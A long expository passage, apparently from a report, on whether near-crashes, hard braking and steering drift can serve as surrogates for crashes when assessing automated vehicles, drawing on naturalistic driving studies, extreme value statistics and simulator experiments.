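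The Swedish method is much stricter than Heinrich's about which events belong in the pyramid, because it requires two road users to be on course to collide. An observer estimates how fast the first one to brake or swerve was going at that moment and how much time was left before they would have collided. The conflict is more severe when the speed is higher and the time is shorter. Heinrich had no comparable way to distinguish harmless slips from nearly fatal ones.

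Laureshyn and Várhelyi report a strong statistical relation between serious conflicts and police-reported accidents, but they warn that converting one into the other "is not very accurate". Hydén's *Relations Between Serious Conflicts and Traffic Accidents* (1975) shows part of the reason. It compared the two at 50 intersections in Malmö and found that the relation depended mainly on the kind of road user involved and the average speed of vehicles through the junction. A conflict-to-accident ratio from slow city streets therefore should not carry over to fast roads, nor should a ratio for cars carry over to cyclists.

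Frequent mild events can even be a good sign. Svensson (1998), in *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective*, studied both ordinary interactions and conflicts at three intersections. The results suggest that a high rate of interactions indicates danger above a certain severity and safety below it. Svensson also found that the site with many interactions spread across the low severities seemed to produce occasional very dangerous ones, while interactions concentrated at fairly high severities seemed to prevent them. This is probably because people take more care after a mild scare.

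Three intersections are a small sample, and the explanation may not apply to automated cars. A robotaxi does not drive more cautiously after a close call unless engineers change its software. When they do, the change applies to every car in the fleet, including those that had no close call.

### A crash that somebody prevented

A pyramid relates the numbers of events at different levels, but it does not show how a trip gets from one level to the next. *Detecting Deviation from Normal Driving Using SHRP2 NDS Data* (Papazikou, Quddus and Thomas, 2016) uses a chain of stages adapted from Tingvall and colleagues. Normal driving gives way to a deviation, such as inattention or a traffic violation. This leads to an emerging situation, in which the car is drifting or too close to another, and then to a critical one, such as a skid. In the last stage, the crash is unavoidable. The chain supports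 the idea of precursors because a car that reaches an early stage more often should, other things being equal, reach the last one more often.

The three events enter this chain at different places. Phantom braking can take a following driver from normal driving to an emerging situation in one step, even if that driver makes no mistake. Snaking is harder to place. Papazikou and colleagues cite a typical standard deviation of lane position of about 0.18 metres for ordinary driving on the road. The car in the earlier example, which sways 0.3 metres to either side, has a standard deviation of 0.21 metres. Its passengers may dislike the rhythm, but it strays little more than a human-driven car. A car on the wrong route may be driving normally in every other respect.

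Papazikou and colleagues define a safety-critical event as one in which a crash was about to happen and a human or a system intervened. The definition is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened without the intervention. Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, define a near miss as a situation in which an accident was avoided more by chance than by anyone's control. From this they derive a testable prediction that if researchers simulate the situation many times with realistic random variation, the share of runs that end in a crash should roughly match real accident statistics.

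Suppose a robotaxi regularly passes parked cars with a small gap and reacts within a tenth of a second if one pulls out. Each such reaction looks like a near miss to a human observer, but it isn't one under Eisemann and colleagues' definition if the car's reaction works reliably.

Phantom braking is simple enough to work through by hand. By the earlier formula for the gap lost, τ × Δv, if both cars travel at 30 metres per second and the front car sheds 10, a driver half a second behind hits it when the reaction time τ exceeds 1.5 seconds, and a driver one second behind hits it when τ exceeds 3. Now invent some traffic. Suppose 1 per cent of phantom brakings happen with a driver half a second behind and 10 per cent with a driver one second behind, and the rest with nobody close. Suppose also that 20 per cent of drivers take longer than 1.5 seconds to react and 1 per cent take longer than 3.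 Then

probability of a crash per event = (0.01 × 0.20) + (0.10 × 0.01) = 0.003

That is three crashes per 1,000 events, and two of the three occur in the 1 per cent of events with a tailgater. A count that ignores following distance would give all 1,000 events the same weight.

The inputs are the weak point. The result depends on the slowest reactions, which are the hardest to observe, and it assumes that tailgaters react like other drivers. Tailgaters might instead watch the car in front more closely, or they might be more careless.

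Researchers also have to decide what to vary when they replay an event. An event on an empty road never leads to a crash if they change only the reactions, but it sometimes does if they also vary the traffic. Varying the traffic is better for judging software, because a car that brakes for a shadow on an empty road would probably brake for the same shadow with a lorry behind it. This is a good reason to count the events that definitions of conflict leave out.

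### Extrapolating to a margin of zero

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record. Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, applied it to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights in Indiana. They recorded eight hours of traffic at each site and measured the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another, on a crossing path, reaching it, so that a time of zero means a collision. Two video-detection systems were too inaccurate, so they measured the times frame by frame.

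The method needs no crash records. One divides the observations into blocks, such as hours or stretches of driving, and keeps only the smallest margin m in each. Flipping the sign, x = −m, makes the most dangerous value the largest. The theory then gives a standard form for how these largest values are distributed, which Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2020), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, use in this version:

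G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here G(x) is the probability that the largest value in a block is no more than x. The location μ sets where the values centre, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the extremes die out. If ξ is negative, there is a limit that the values never pass. A crash means that x reaches zero, so

probability of a crash in a block = 1 − G(0) = 1 − exp{ −[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

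Suppose, with invented numbers, that each block is 100 miles of motorway and that m is the smallest time to collision with the car behind. Let μ = −2 seconds, σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.1. The square bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and 0.5 to the power of 10 is about 0.00098. The probability of a crash is therefore about 0.00098 per block, or one crash in roughly 100,000 miles. Changing only the shape gives very different answers:

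| Shape ξ | Blocks with a margin under 1.2 seconds | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limiting case of the formula) | 13% | 15,000 |
| −0.10 | 10% | 100,000 |
| −0.15 | 9% | 1,000,000 |
| −0.20 | 7% | No crashes possible |

An analyst would need a lot of driving to tell 10 per cent from 9 per cent, yet the crash rate differs tenfold between those two rows. Songchitruksa and Tarko had a similar problem. Their estimates bore a promising relation to actual crash counts, but had a large variance because they came from only eight hours of observation. In a simulation, they found that a few weeks of observation at each site would give about the same precision as three years of crash counts.

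Cavadas and colleagues list the method's advantages over counting conflicts. It does not assume a fixed ratio between conflicts and accidents, and it estimates the risk from how the margins vary, without accident data. It can also account for two dangers together. Their driving simulator study combined the margin to an oncoming car with the margin to the car just overtaken. A similar model could combine an automated car's distance from the obstacle it brakes for with its distance from the driver behind.

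The method also assumes that the process behind the margins is smooth enough to extrapolate beyond what anyone has observed. This is reasonable for phantom braking with a driver behind, because a slightly slower reaction or harder stop shrinks the margin only slightly. It is not reasonable for a car that fails to detect a stationary lorry. Such a car may drive a million miles with generous margins to everything it detects, then hit the lorry at full speed with no earlier trend of shrinking margins.

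If an emergency braking system in the following car brakes whenever the time to collision falls below about a second, margins of 1.5 seconds may be common and margins of 0.5 seconds almost absent. Extrapolating from the 1.5-second margins will then predict too many crashes. For snaking, a margin of zero to the lane line means that the car has crossed the line, so a crash estimate also needs the probability that the car then hits something.

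### Two conditions for a valid substitute

All these arguments depend on the lesser event resembling the crash it stands in for. Guo and colleagues proposed two conditions for judging whether near-crashes could replace crashes in research on distracted drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) restates them as a similar causal mechanism and a strong correlation between the frequencies of the two events. It adds that checking the mechanism takes expert knowledge and detailed crash investigations. Researchers have mostly tested the correlation, including in the studies of human drivers that supply most of the evidence.

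Hard stops and crashes both become more common in dense traffic, so roads with many of one will tend to have many of the other even if no hard stop ever led to a crash. A highway authority can still use this correlation to find dangerous roads, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether a new software version is safer, because the new version may brake less on the same roads without any change in the danger. Li and colleagues note that some researchers judge a surrogate by whether it leads to the same conclusion as crashes would, and so its validity depends on the purpose.

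Phantom braking shares a mechanism with crashes in which the automated car is hit from behind. Snaking may share one with drifting out of the lane, if the same steering or lane-detection fault causes both. Most wrong turns probably don't share a mechanism with crashes, except those that are dangerous in themselves, such as entering a road against the traffic.

### Cause, symptom or response

Human drivers usually brake hard because something has appeared in front of the car, so Li and colleagues interpret hard braking as an evasive manoeuvre. A driver who often needs to brake hard is probably often in danger, perhaps from following too closely or looking away. In phantom braking, an automated car brakes when there is no hazard, for example in response to a shadow. This puts the car at risk of being hit from behind rather than of hitting something ahead. A finding that people who often brake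 hard crash more therefore does not transfer directly to automated cars that brake this way.

Arguably, data on rear-end crashes after human drivers brake hard are largely relevant to phantom braking, because the gap to the car behind shrinks in the same way whether a person or an automated system brakes.

Another reply is that phantom braking may be a symptom of poor perception. Software that mistakes a shadow for a lorry might also dismiss a real lorry as a shadow and hit it. This is plausible if the software is bad at telling obstacles from shadows, but if it brakes for nothing because engineers set its braking threshold low, it will miss fewer real obstacles. Two fleets with the same rate of phantom braking could therefore have very different risks of a frontal crash.

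One way to tell the roles apart is to ask what would happen to crashes if engineers removed the event and changed nothing else:

| Role | Example | Effect on crashes of removing only the event |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Phantom braking with a tailgater behind | Fewer rear-end crashes |
| Symptom | Snaking because the software misreads lane lines | Little change, because the misreading remains |
| Response | A hard stop for a child in the road | More crashes |

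The same event can fall into several rows. A late stop for a real car is a response to that car, a symptom of slow detection and a possible cause of a crash from behind. Without the stop, the automated vehicle could hit the car. Detecting the car earlier would remove the need for a hard stop and reduce both kinds of crash.

### The risk of optimising the count

A company has a reason to reduce hard braking if it must report it or if customers complain about it. Manuele cites a 2004 bulletin from DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company, which observed that when small incidents are managed effectively, their rate falls but the major accident rate stays the same or rises slightly. This claim is about industry in general, and a rise could have other explanations. In automated driving, though, it is easy to describe how managing small incidents could cause such a rise.

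Suppose a fleet has 600 phantom brakings per million miles, each with an invented 0.003 probability of causing a crash. Over the same distance it meets 400 real obstacles and hits 0.5 per cent of them because it fails to brake. Engineers then raise the confidence that the software needs before it brakes. Phantom brakings fall to 200, but the share of missed obstacles rises to 1 per cent.

| Per million miles | Before | After |
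|---|---|---|
| Phantom brakings | 600 | 200 |
| All hard stops | 998 | 596 |
| Crashes from behind after phantom braking | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Crashes into missed obstacles | 2 | 4 |
| Total crashes | 3.8 | 4.6 |

In this invented example, hard stops fall by 40 per cent and crashes rise by 21 per cent. The crashes also become more severe on average, because a car that never brakes hits the obstacle at full speed, while most rear-end crashes happen after the follower has slowed down. With other numbers the change would have reduced crashes, and nobody could tell from the braking count whether crashes had risen or fallen.

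A reporting threshold gives developers a more direct incentive to limit braking. California's rule for test fleets counts braking only above 5 metres per second squared, so a car that never brakes harder than 4.9 would have no reportable events. At 30 metres per second it would need 92 metres to stop, against 56 metres at a deceleration of 8. If an obstacle appeared 80 metres ahead, the car braking at 8 would stop well short, and the car with the limit would hit it at about 11 metres per second (24 mph). This can happen without any intent to avoid reports, because tuning the brakes for passenger comfort also favours gentler braking.

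Companies still have good reason to reduce phantom braking. Better perception reduces both phantom stops and missed obstacles, and regulators can check for it by requiring a second measure alongside the count of phantom stops, such as how close the car came to each real obstacle before it stopped. Engineers can also run the new software on recordings of real hazards that the old version handled correctly. If phantom braking falls while the car keeps the same distance from real obstacles and the new version still stops for every recorded hazard, perception has probably improved.

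## What studies of human drivers show

Researchers need recordings of both crashes and close calls, made in the same cars with the same methods, to work out how often a close call turns into a crash. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute made the first large set of these recordings in the early 2000s. Feng Guo, a statistician there, has since worked on four of the main studies, which cover near-crashes, drivers who brake hard and roads where people brake hard. The evidence therefore comes from fewer researchers than the number of papers suggests.

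### The 100-Car study

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) recorded 241 people driving for almost 43,000 hours, over 12 to 13 months per car. Each of the 100 cars had five video channels and an array of sensors, and participants owned 78 of the cars. The drivers had no special instructions and no experimenter beside them, and the recordings include severe drowsiness, impairment and aggressive driving.

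The public version of the 100-Car data has 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, one fewer of each than the original count. Yiru Jiao, in *Trajectory reconstruction of crashes and near-crashes from 100-Car NDS time-series data*, notes that 75 per cent of the single-vehicle crashes were low-force contacts or tyre strikes. These data can therefore show little about fatal crashes.

In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used the recordings to test whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. This requires that the two share a mechanism and that their frequencies rise and fall together. The researchers could not test the mechanism directly, so they compared the factors present in each event, such as distraction, weather and heavy traffic. Crashes had 2.04 factors on average and near-crashes 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes.

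Crashes and near-crashes differed most clearly in the driver's reaction. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver braked or steered in all 377 near-crashes for which reviewers recorded a response. The driver did nothing in nine of the 14 comparable crashes. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a near-crash requires an evasive manoeuvre by somebody. Guo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter, because the reaction comes last and the causes come earlier. That is reasonable for studying whether drowsiness is dangerous, but less helpful for estimating the probability that an event leads to a crash, which depends largely on whether somebody reacts in time.

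Guo and colleagues also checked whether the people with many near-crashes were the people who crashed. For 234 drivers they fitted

log(expected crashes) = −2.31 + 0.21 × (number of near-crashes)

In the equation fitted to the 100-Car data, each additional near-crash multiplies a driver's expected number of crashes by e^0.21, or about 1.23. A driver with no near-crashes has an expected 0.10 crashes over the study, and a driver with ten has 0.81. This is the strongest sign in the data that events and crashes are correlated, but the equation does not adjust for miles driven, and people who drove more would have had more of both. It also ignores the order of events, so a near-crash in November can count as a predictor of a crash the previous March.

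### The ratio is not constant

The whole study has about 11 near-crashes for each crash, but that average hides large differences between kinds of conflict:

| Conflict in the 100-Car study | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
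| Oncoming traffic | 0 | 27 | No crashes |

Phantom braking mostly creates conflicts with the vehicle behind. Snaking could create single-vehicle conflicts or conflicts with a car in the next lane. The ratios of near-crashes to crashes for these two types differ by a factor of more than 50, although the ratio for next-lane conflicts depends on a single crash. Drivers had 155 near-crashes and no crashes when approaching a vehicle moving at a slower constant speed, but five crashes and two near-crashes after losing control at excessive speed.

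The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also changes with road conditions. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers had 42 near-crashes per crash on dry roads but only 7 on wet, icy or snowy ones. A fleet that expanded from dry cities to snowy ones would need a new ratio, and measuring it would probably require a few crashes in the new conditions.

Guo and colleagues show with invented numbers why a varying ratio distorts conclusions about risk. Suppose drivers are distracted in 10 of 15 crashes and in 50 of 150 samples of ordinary driving. The odds ratio, a measure of how strongly distraction goes with crashing, is

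(10 × 100) / (5 × 50) = 4

Adding 45 near-crashes, with drivers distracted in 30 of them, the same share as in the crashes, leaves the odds ratio at 4 and narrows its 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4–11.8 to 2.1–7.5. If drivers are distracted in only 15 of the 45, the odds ratio falls to 1.43 and is no longer statistically significant, so distraction looks harmless.

The real data had a milder form of this problem. Adding near-crashes narrowed the intervals but also lowered the estimated risk of every factor tested, so the researchers treat the combined figures as lower bounds. For automated cars, the same bias could hide the worst faults, such as a failure to detect stationary lorries, because these cause crashes with few near-crashes beforehand.

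Definitions can change the ratio even more than road conditions do. In *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions*, Peng, Sotelo and colleagues (2020) had 51 people drive an instrumented car around Wuhan, China. Their system flagged any deceleration of 1.5 m/s² or any time to collision under 3 seconds, and they then watched the video to remove harmless cases. This left 3,374 near-crashes and one crash in about 5,100 kilometres, or one near-crash every 1.5 kilometres. Drivers in the 100-Car study, which defined near-crashes differently, had one about every 4,200 kilometres.

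### SHRP 2

The largest American study of this type is part of the Second Strategic Highway Research Program, or SHRP 2, which recorded more than 3,000 drivers from 2010 to 2013. It covered about 35 million vehicle miles and 5.4 million trips, according to a web *Overview* of the study. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, analysts ran a dozen trigger algorithms on the trip files, checked the results by hand, and confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. The deceleration trigger had the highest share of genuine events. The analysts also prepared 20,000 samples of ordinary driving for comparison.

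The two American studies report similar crash rates but very different near-crash rates. SHRP 2 has one crash per 23,000 miles, against one per 29,000 in the 100-Car study, but only one near-crash per 13,000 miles, a fifth of the earlier rate. The analysts probably searched the recordings differently, since drivers are unlikely to have become five times better at avoiding close calls while crashing slightly more often. The first SHRP 2 count also seems to have been incomplete, since CHOP's *Why Studying Near Crashes Matters* describes an analysis of 4,818 near-crashes from the same study. Even that figure gives less than half the 100-Car rate. Because two projects with closely related methods can differ this much on human drivers, comparing robotaxi companies' near-crash rates is of little use unless the companies use the same triggers and reviewers.

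One remedy is to grade near-crashes by severity instead of treating them all alike. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) explains that this is difficult because a near-crash has no impact to measure. Its successor, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), applied manual ratings to 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes and compared them with crashes of four severity levels and with ordinary driving. The researchers concluded that near-crashes can inform models of moderate and severe events, but that their validity still needs work for extreme crashes, where a substitute would be most useful.

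### Drivers who brake hard or steer badly

A high-g event is recorded when a car accelerates, brakes or swerves beyond a set threshold, so no reviewer has to judge whether a collision was close. Liu, Racz and colleagues (2022) review earlier work in *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* and conclude that it generally supports high-g events as predictors of crash risk. They add that the best measure for studying distraction may not be the best for finding high-risk drivers. Mao, Guo and colleagues aimed to find high-risk drivers in the study that produced the 0.47 g cut-off.

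Studies that compare drivers are more relevant to automated cars than studies that compare roads. But their results depend on differences between people, whose habits tend to last from one year to the next. The cars in a fleet are in effect one driver, so there is little to compare, and an update can change how they drive overnight.

The closest evidence on snaking in human drivers is Huizhong Guo's 2021 dissertation on SHRP 2, *Assessing Driver Behavior in the Context of Driving Environment* (a different Guo from the near-crash study). She measured how far each driver departed from the average driving style on similar roads. On urban interstates, drivers at higher risk of a crash tended to steer less steadily than the others. This association does not show that the unsteady steering came first. A driver who weaves may also be drowsy or distracted, which would cause crashes even without the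 weaving. A badly tuned steering controller has neither problem, so the finding applies to automated driving only if the software's weaving comes from a weakness that also causes crashes, such as misreading lane lines.

### Detecting hard braking by phone

Virginia Tech's *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking* (2021) reports that Google took an interest in the driver-level research while developing a Google Maps feature that steers users away from places where people tend to brake hard. Google uses hard braking to assess roads rather than drivers, and that use needs its own evidence.

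Hard braking is difficult to detect with a phone, because a phone that falls off the seat also records a sharp acceleration. Liu and colleagues used data from drivers who connect their phones to the car through Android Auto, which gives access to the car's wheel speed. They labelled an event as hard braking if the wheel speed fell at 5 m/s² or more, the same deceleration as in California's reporting rule. They trained a neural network to recognise those events from five seconds of phone data alone. At one setting, it found 60 per cent of the hard-braking events, and 87 per cent of the events it flagged were real. Detectors that used only a threshold on the phone's acceleration or satellite speed did far worse.

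With the network, Google can count hard braking for phone users whose cars supply no data. Liu and colleagues compared the resulting rates with collision records in California, Chicago, New York City, Seattle and Washington, D.C. The two correlated across road segments, and in most cases the correlation rose as the researchers raised the confidence required to count a braking event. This suggests that the correlation comes from real braking rather than from false detections, such as phones falling off seats. However, they divided collisions by the distance people drove with Google Maps navigation, so a road used mostly by locals who drive without it will look more dangerous than it is.

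### The 2026 study of California and Virginia

Li and colleagues, a team from Google, Virginia Tech and two other universities, went further by adjusting for the type of road. They matched ten years of police-reported crashes in the two states with hard-braking events from Android Auto, which were based directly on wheel speed. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) gives the threshold as 3 m/s², or about 0.31 g. That would include a car slowing from 70 to 50 mph in two seconds, which California's rule for automated test vehicles misses.

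The study covers about 100,000 road segments in California and 66,000 in Virginia, with 1.7 million crashes in total. Hard-braking events appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. The braking data came from September 2025 and the crash counts are monthly, so this figure seems to compare one month of braking with one month of crashes. Ten years of crashes would cover many more segments.

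Li and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. For each segment,

expected crashes = traffic × length × years × exp(β₀ + β log(braking rate) + other road features)

The other features are road type, number of lanes, changes in that number, ramps and how sharply the road turns. The coefficient β was 0.23 in Virginia (standard error 0.02) and 0.02 in California (standard error 0.007). Both are statistically significant, but Virginia's is more than ten times as large.

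The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms are the usual choice in such models, and with them a doubling of the braking rate multiplies expected crashes by 2^β. That gives the following increases over a road that is otherwise the same:

| Hard-braking rate | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 17% more crashes | 1% more crashes |
| Ten times as high | 70% more crashes | 5% more crashes |
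| Seventy times as high | 166% more crashes | 9% more crashes |

If the logarithms were base 10, a doubling would mean only 7 per cent more crashes in Virginia and 0.6 per cent more in California. Whichever base was used, the California effect is tiny, and it is statistically significant because the sample is so large.

The bottom row corresponds to the researchers' own example, the merge of Interstate 880 traffic into Highway 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The braking rate there is about 70 times the average for California freeways, and the site has had more than 80 crashes in ten years. By the California coefficient, 70 times the braking is associated with only 9 per cent more crashes, while the presence of a ramp is associated with 3.5 times as many. The braking data correctly identified a dangerous merge, but a map of ramps and traffic volumes might have identified it too.

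A low braking count can also be misleading. Segments with no hard braking had slightly more crashes per mile than those with the lowest rates above zero. Li and colleagues explain that the segments with none usually had too little traffic for anyone to brake hard during the month.

### Roads, not vehicles

Such a correlation can help a highway authority choose which junction to rebuild first, but it can't rank vehicles by risk. If one fleet brakes hard twice as often as another on the same roads, both fleets' data will still rank the same merge first. Arora and Li acknowledge this, writing that the results "do not draw conclusions about location-independent driving behavior risk".

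Li and colleagues measured braking at the end of the ten years in which the crashes happened, so they used later braking to explain earlier crashes. The study therefore also does not show that braking predicts future crashes. They acknowledge the mismatch and limit their conclusion to things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits.

The number of hard-braking events per crash also varies too much for a single ratio to convert braking counts into crash counts. Li and colleagues' averages work out to roughly 600 events per crash on California's freeways and 4,000 on its local roads. *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data to Screen Network* (2025) cites an earlier figure of about 147 in work zones and notes that acceleration thresholds have since changed.

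Other studies of connected vehicles disagree about whether harsh braking goes with more or fewer crashes. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026), from New Jersey, supports using harsh braking as an early sign of danger to complement crash records. In *Use of Harsh-Braking Data from Connected Vehicles as a Surrogate Safety Measure*, Edelmann (2022) found that harsh braking went with fewer expected crashes, and interpreted the events as conflicts that drivers had resolved by braking. Both findings could hold for the roads studied, if harsh braking is a sign of danger in some places and of successful avoidance in others. In June 2025, the proposal *Assessing the Reliability of Hard Braking and Other Vehicle-Based Metrics* (2025) still listed the question as a critical, unfunded research need.

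### What carries over to automated cars

The differences between roads should partly carry over to automated driving. A short merge at high speed is hard for any driver, and hard-braking rates in California are about ten times as high on local roads as on controlled-access highways. A robotaxi service that works mainly on city streets would therefore look far worse on this measure than one on freeways, even with identical software. Analysts can use human data to estimate the expected rate for each road segment and compare a fleet with people driving on the same roads, as long as they use the same hard-braking threshold for both.

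Evidence on following drivers also applies to automated driving, as long as people drive the cars behind. In the 100-Car study, the 12 crashes and 70 near-crashes with a following vehicle are more relevant to phantom braking than the much larger number of conflicts with a vehicle ahead, but they are too few to give a precise ratio of near-crashes to crashes.

The link between hard braking and a bad driver depends most on human behaviour, because it comes from people noticing real hazards late. The road data may already mix human and automated braking, because it is impossible to tell from wheel speed whether the driver or an emergency braking system slowed the car.

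Of these studies, the closest to a direct test is a naturalistic study, described by Sheldon, of people driving commercially available Level 2 cars. The researchers observed 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, none of which involved a takeover request from the car. They found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and how much drivers used the automation. This is mildly reassuring about using the systems, but five minor crashes are too few to show whether near-crashes in these cars predict serious crashes.

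A proper test would compare the crash rates of software versions that brake hard at different rates. Suppose the worse version has 50 per cent more front-to-rear injury crashes than the better one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 80 crashes from the better version and 120 from the worse. Waymo has had one such crash per 3.1 million miles, so each version would have to drive roughly 250 million miles. At the company's pace in the second quarter of 2026, driving both versions that far would take about two and a half years, during which engineers could not change either one. Counting minor bumps as well would shorten the test, but it would then measure a less important outcome.

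## Simulator and test-track experiments

Researchers can stage the event in a simulator or on a closed track instead of waiting for 250 million miles of driving. They choose when a car brakes or drifts and measure how people respond. The results help estimate the probability that an event leads to a crash, which is the least certain quantity in the earlier formula, but only for the speeds, gaps and drivers in the experiment.

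### When a driver's own car brakes for nothing

In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), Paula, Bauder and colleagues tested 32 drivers in a shortened VW Golf on a moving platform. A simulated Level 2 system drove the car along a country road behind another car, which moved into a left-turn lane and slowed. Just before the participant's car passed it, the emergency braking system wrongly detected the turning car as an obstacle. The system showed a collision warning, sounded an alarm and braked at 5 m/s² while a lorry followed. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

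Seven of the 32 participants cancelled the braking before the car stopped. Nine more put a foot on the accelerator but never pressed it, seven pressed the brake, and nine did not move their right foot at all. Half the participants had read an information sheet, based on Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, that explained how to cancel the braking. Two of those 16 did so, compared with five of the 16 who had not read the sheet. The sheet evidently did little good, though the groups are too small for the difference to mean much.

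The seven drivers who succeeded in overriding the braking took 0.82 seconds on average to start moving their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. In that time, a car braking at 5 m/s² slows by about 9.5 metres per second (21 mph). At the system's set speed of 100 km/h, this is just enough to cause a collision if the driver behind is following by half a second and takes 1.5 seconds to react, so even a successful override may come too late.

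Paula and colleagues conclude that the other 25 drivers could not override the braking, but some of them may have chosen not to. Drivers who trust a collision warning have good reason to stay off the accelerator. Half the participants had also just seen the car drift into the oncoming lane in the other part of the experiment, which may have made them warier.

Some cars do not allow this kind of override. In the system described in the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System*, the accelerator has no effect during emergency braking. The deceleration throws the driver forward, which can push a foot resting on the accelerator further down, and the car may then speed up as soon as the brakes release. In a car where the accelerator cancels the braking, the same movement could cancel a stop the driver needs.

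False braking also affects how often drivers shift their gaze. In *Aktive Gefahrenbremsungen*, Fuchs, Abendroth and Bruder report a track experiment with 60 car drivers and 30 lorry drivers, which six vehicle manufacturers and suppliers commissioned. Participants followed a trailer fitted with the rear end of a car at 60 km/h (37 mph), keeping 20 to 25 metres behind. Over nine laps, each had two justified automatic brakings, two false ones and one critical approach without help from the system. Car drivers made about twice as many gaze shifts per second during the false brakings as during the critical approach.

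Fuchs and colleagues think the drivers were searching for the cause, and warn that they could miss something important ahead while doing so. This is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect, since a trailer in front gives drivers an obvious place to look. Skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, rose about as high in the false brakings as in the real emergencies.

### When the car in front brakes

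In the German doctoral thesis *Objektive Bewertung der Kontrollierbarkeit nicht situationsgerechter Reaktionen umfeldsensorbasierter Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, Weitzel (2013) tested drivers following the same kind of trailer. A towing car pulls the trailer on a cable. When the trailer brakes, the cable unwinds from a winch and the gap to the participant's car shrinks. If a radar on the trailer detects an imminent collision, the winch locks and the towing car pulls the trailer away. Because participants cannot hit the trailer, Weitzel calculated how close their cars would have come to it if both vehicles had kept braking at their final rate.

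The participants drove at 60 km/h and did not know the purpose of the test. Weitzel estimated the largest share who would have crashed that was consistent with the data, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Braking of the vehicle in front | Driver behind | Drivers | Upper limit on share who would crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 m/s² to a stop | Attentive | 12 | 3% |
| 9 m/s² to a stop | Attentive | 12 | 23% |
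| 3 m/s² for 0.75 seconds, then 9 m/s² | Attentive | 14 | 1% |
| 6.5 m/s² to a stop | Reading a text in the passenger footwell | 14 | 18% |

Weitzel estimated these figures by fitting a normal distribution to the smallest gaps of 12 to 14 drivers and calculating how much of it could lie below zero, so they are not crash rates. With so few drivers, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, as it did in the extreme value calculations. Radar measurement errors, such as 0.8 metres for distance, also widen the spread. Weitzel counted drivers as crashing even if they would have braked harder after the trailer pulled away, which makes the estimates more cautious.

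Attentive drivers reacted about equally fast to all three kinds of braking. A gentle start left significantly larger gaps than full braking from the outset, although Weitzel had suspected that it might be harder to notice. This is probably because the front vehicle loses only 2.25 metres per second in the first 0.75 seconds, against 6.75 with full braking.

This supports a proposal in *Vision Zero* (2019) to brake earlier and limit the jerk, so that a false alarm does less harm and engineers can set a lower threshold for braking. Emergency systems brake abruptly at the last moment, so manufacturers tune them for very few false alarms and activate them only at low speeds. A lower threshold would presumably make false slowdowns more common.

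Weitzel could not test the most dangerous case in his simulations, a following gap of 0.7 seconds, on the track because participants in an unfamiliar car would not follow that closely. For full braking at 60 km/h with such short gaps, his simulation rated 100 per cent of cases uncontrollable, though its method rounds risk upwards. He assumed that such gaps make up a quarter of driving. The track tests and simulation do not establish how real tailgaters react.

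Drivers judged their own actions poorly. In the three attentive groups, fewer than 10 per cent felt they had rather lost control. Many said they had braked lightly, although everyone in the 6.5 m/s² test had braked at more than 5 m/s², the rate that California's rule treats as reportable. Studies that rely on drivers' own accounts of such events are likely to contain similar errors.

### When the steering drifts

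Experiments on steering usually stage a silent failure, in which the automation goes wrong without warning the driver. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had 20 people supervise a simulated car on a bend at 18 mph. Partway through each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, so that it drifted towards the edge of the road. If nobody had acted, the car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds in the fastest of the 28 versions of the failure and 19.5 seconds in the slowest. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

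Mole and colleagues measured how much time to line crossing was left at the moment of takeover. For an attentive driver, the average was

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

where both times are in seconds. The reaction time is the difference between the two.

| Time available | Average reaction time | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 1.3 s | 1.2 s |
| 5 s | 2.9 s | 2.1 s |
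| 9 s | 5.4 s | 3.6 s |

Here, drivers responded more slowly to slower drifts, so each extra second available added only about a third of a second of safety margin, rather than the full second it would add if reaction time were constant. A fixed driver reaction time is therefore a poor basis for predicting what happens when a car weaves gently.

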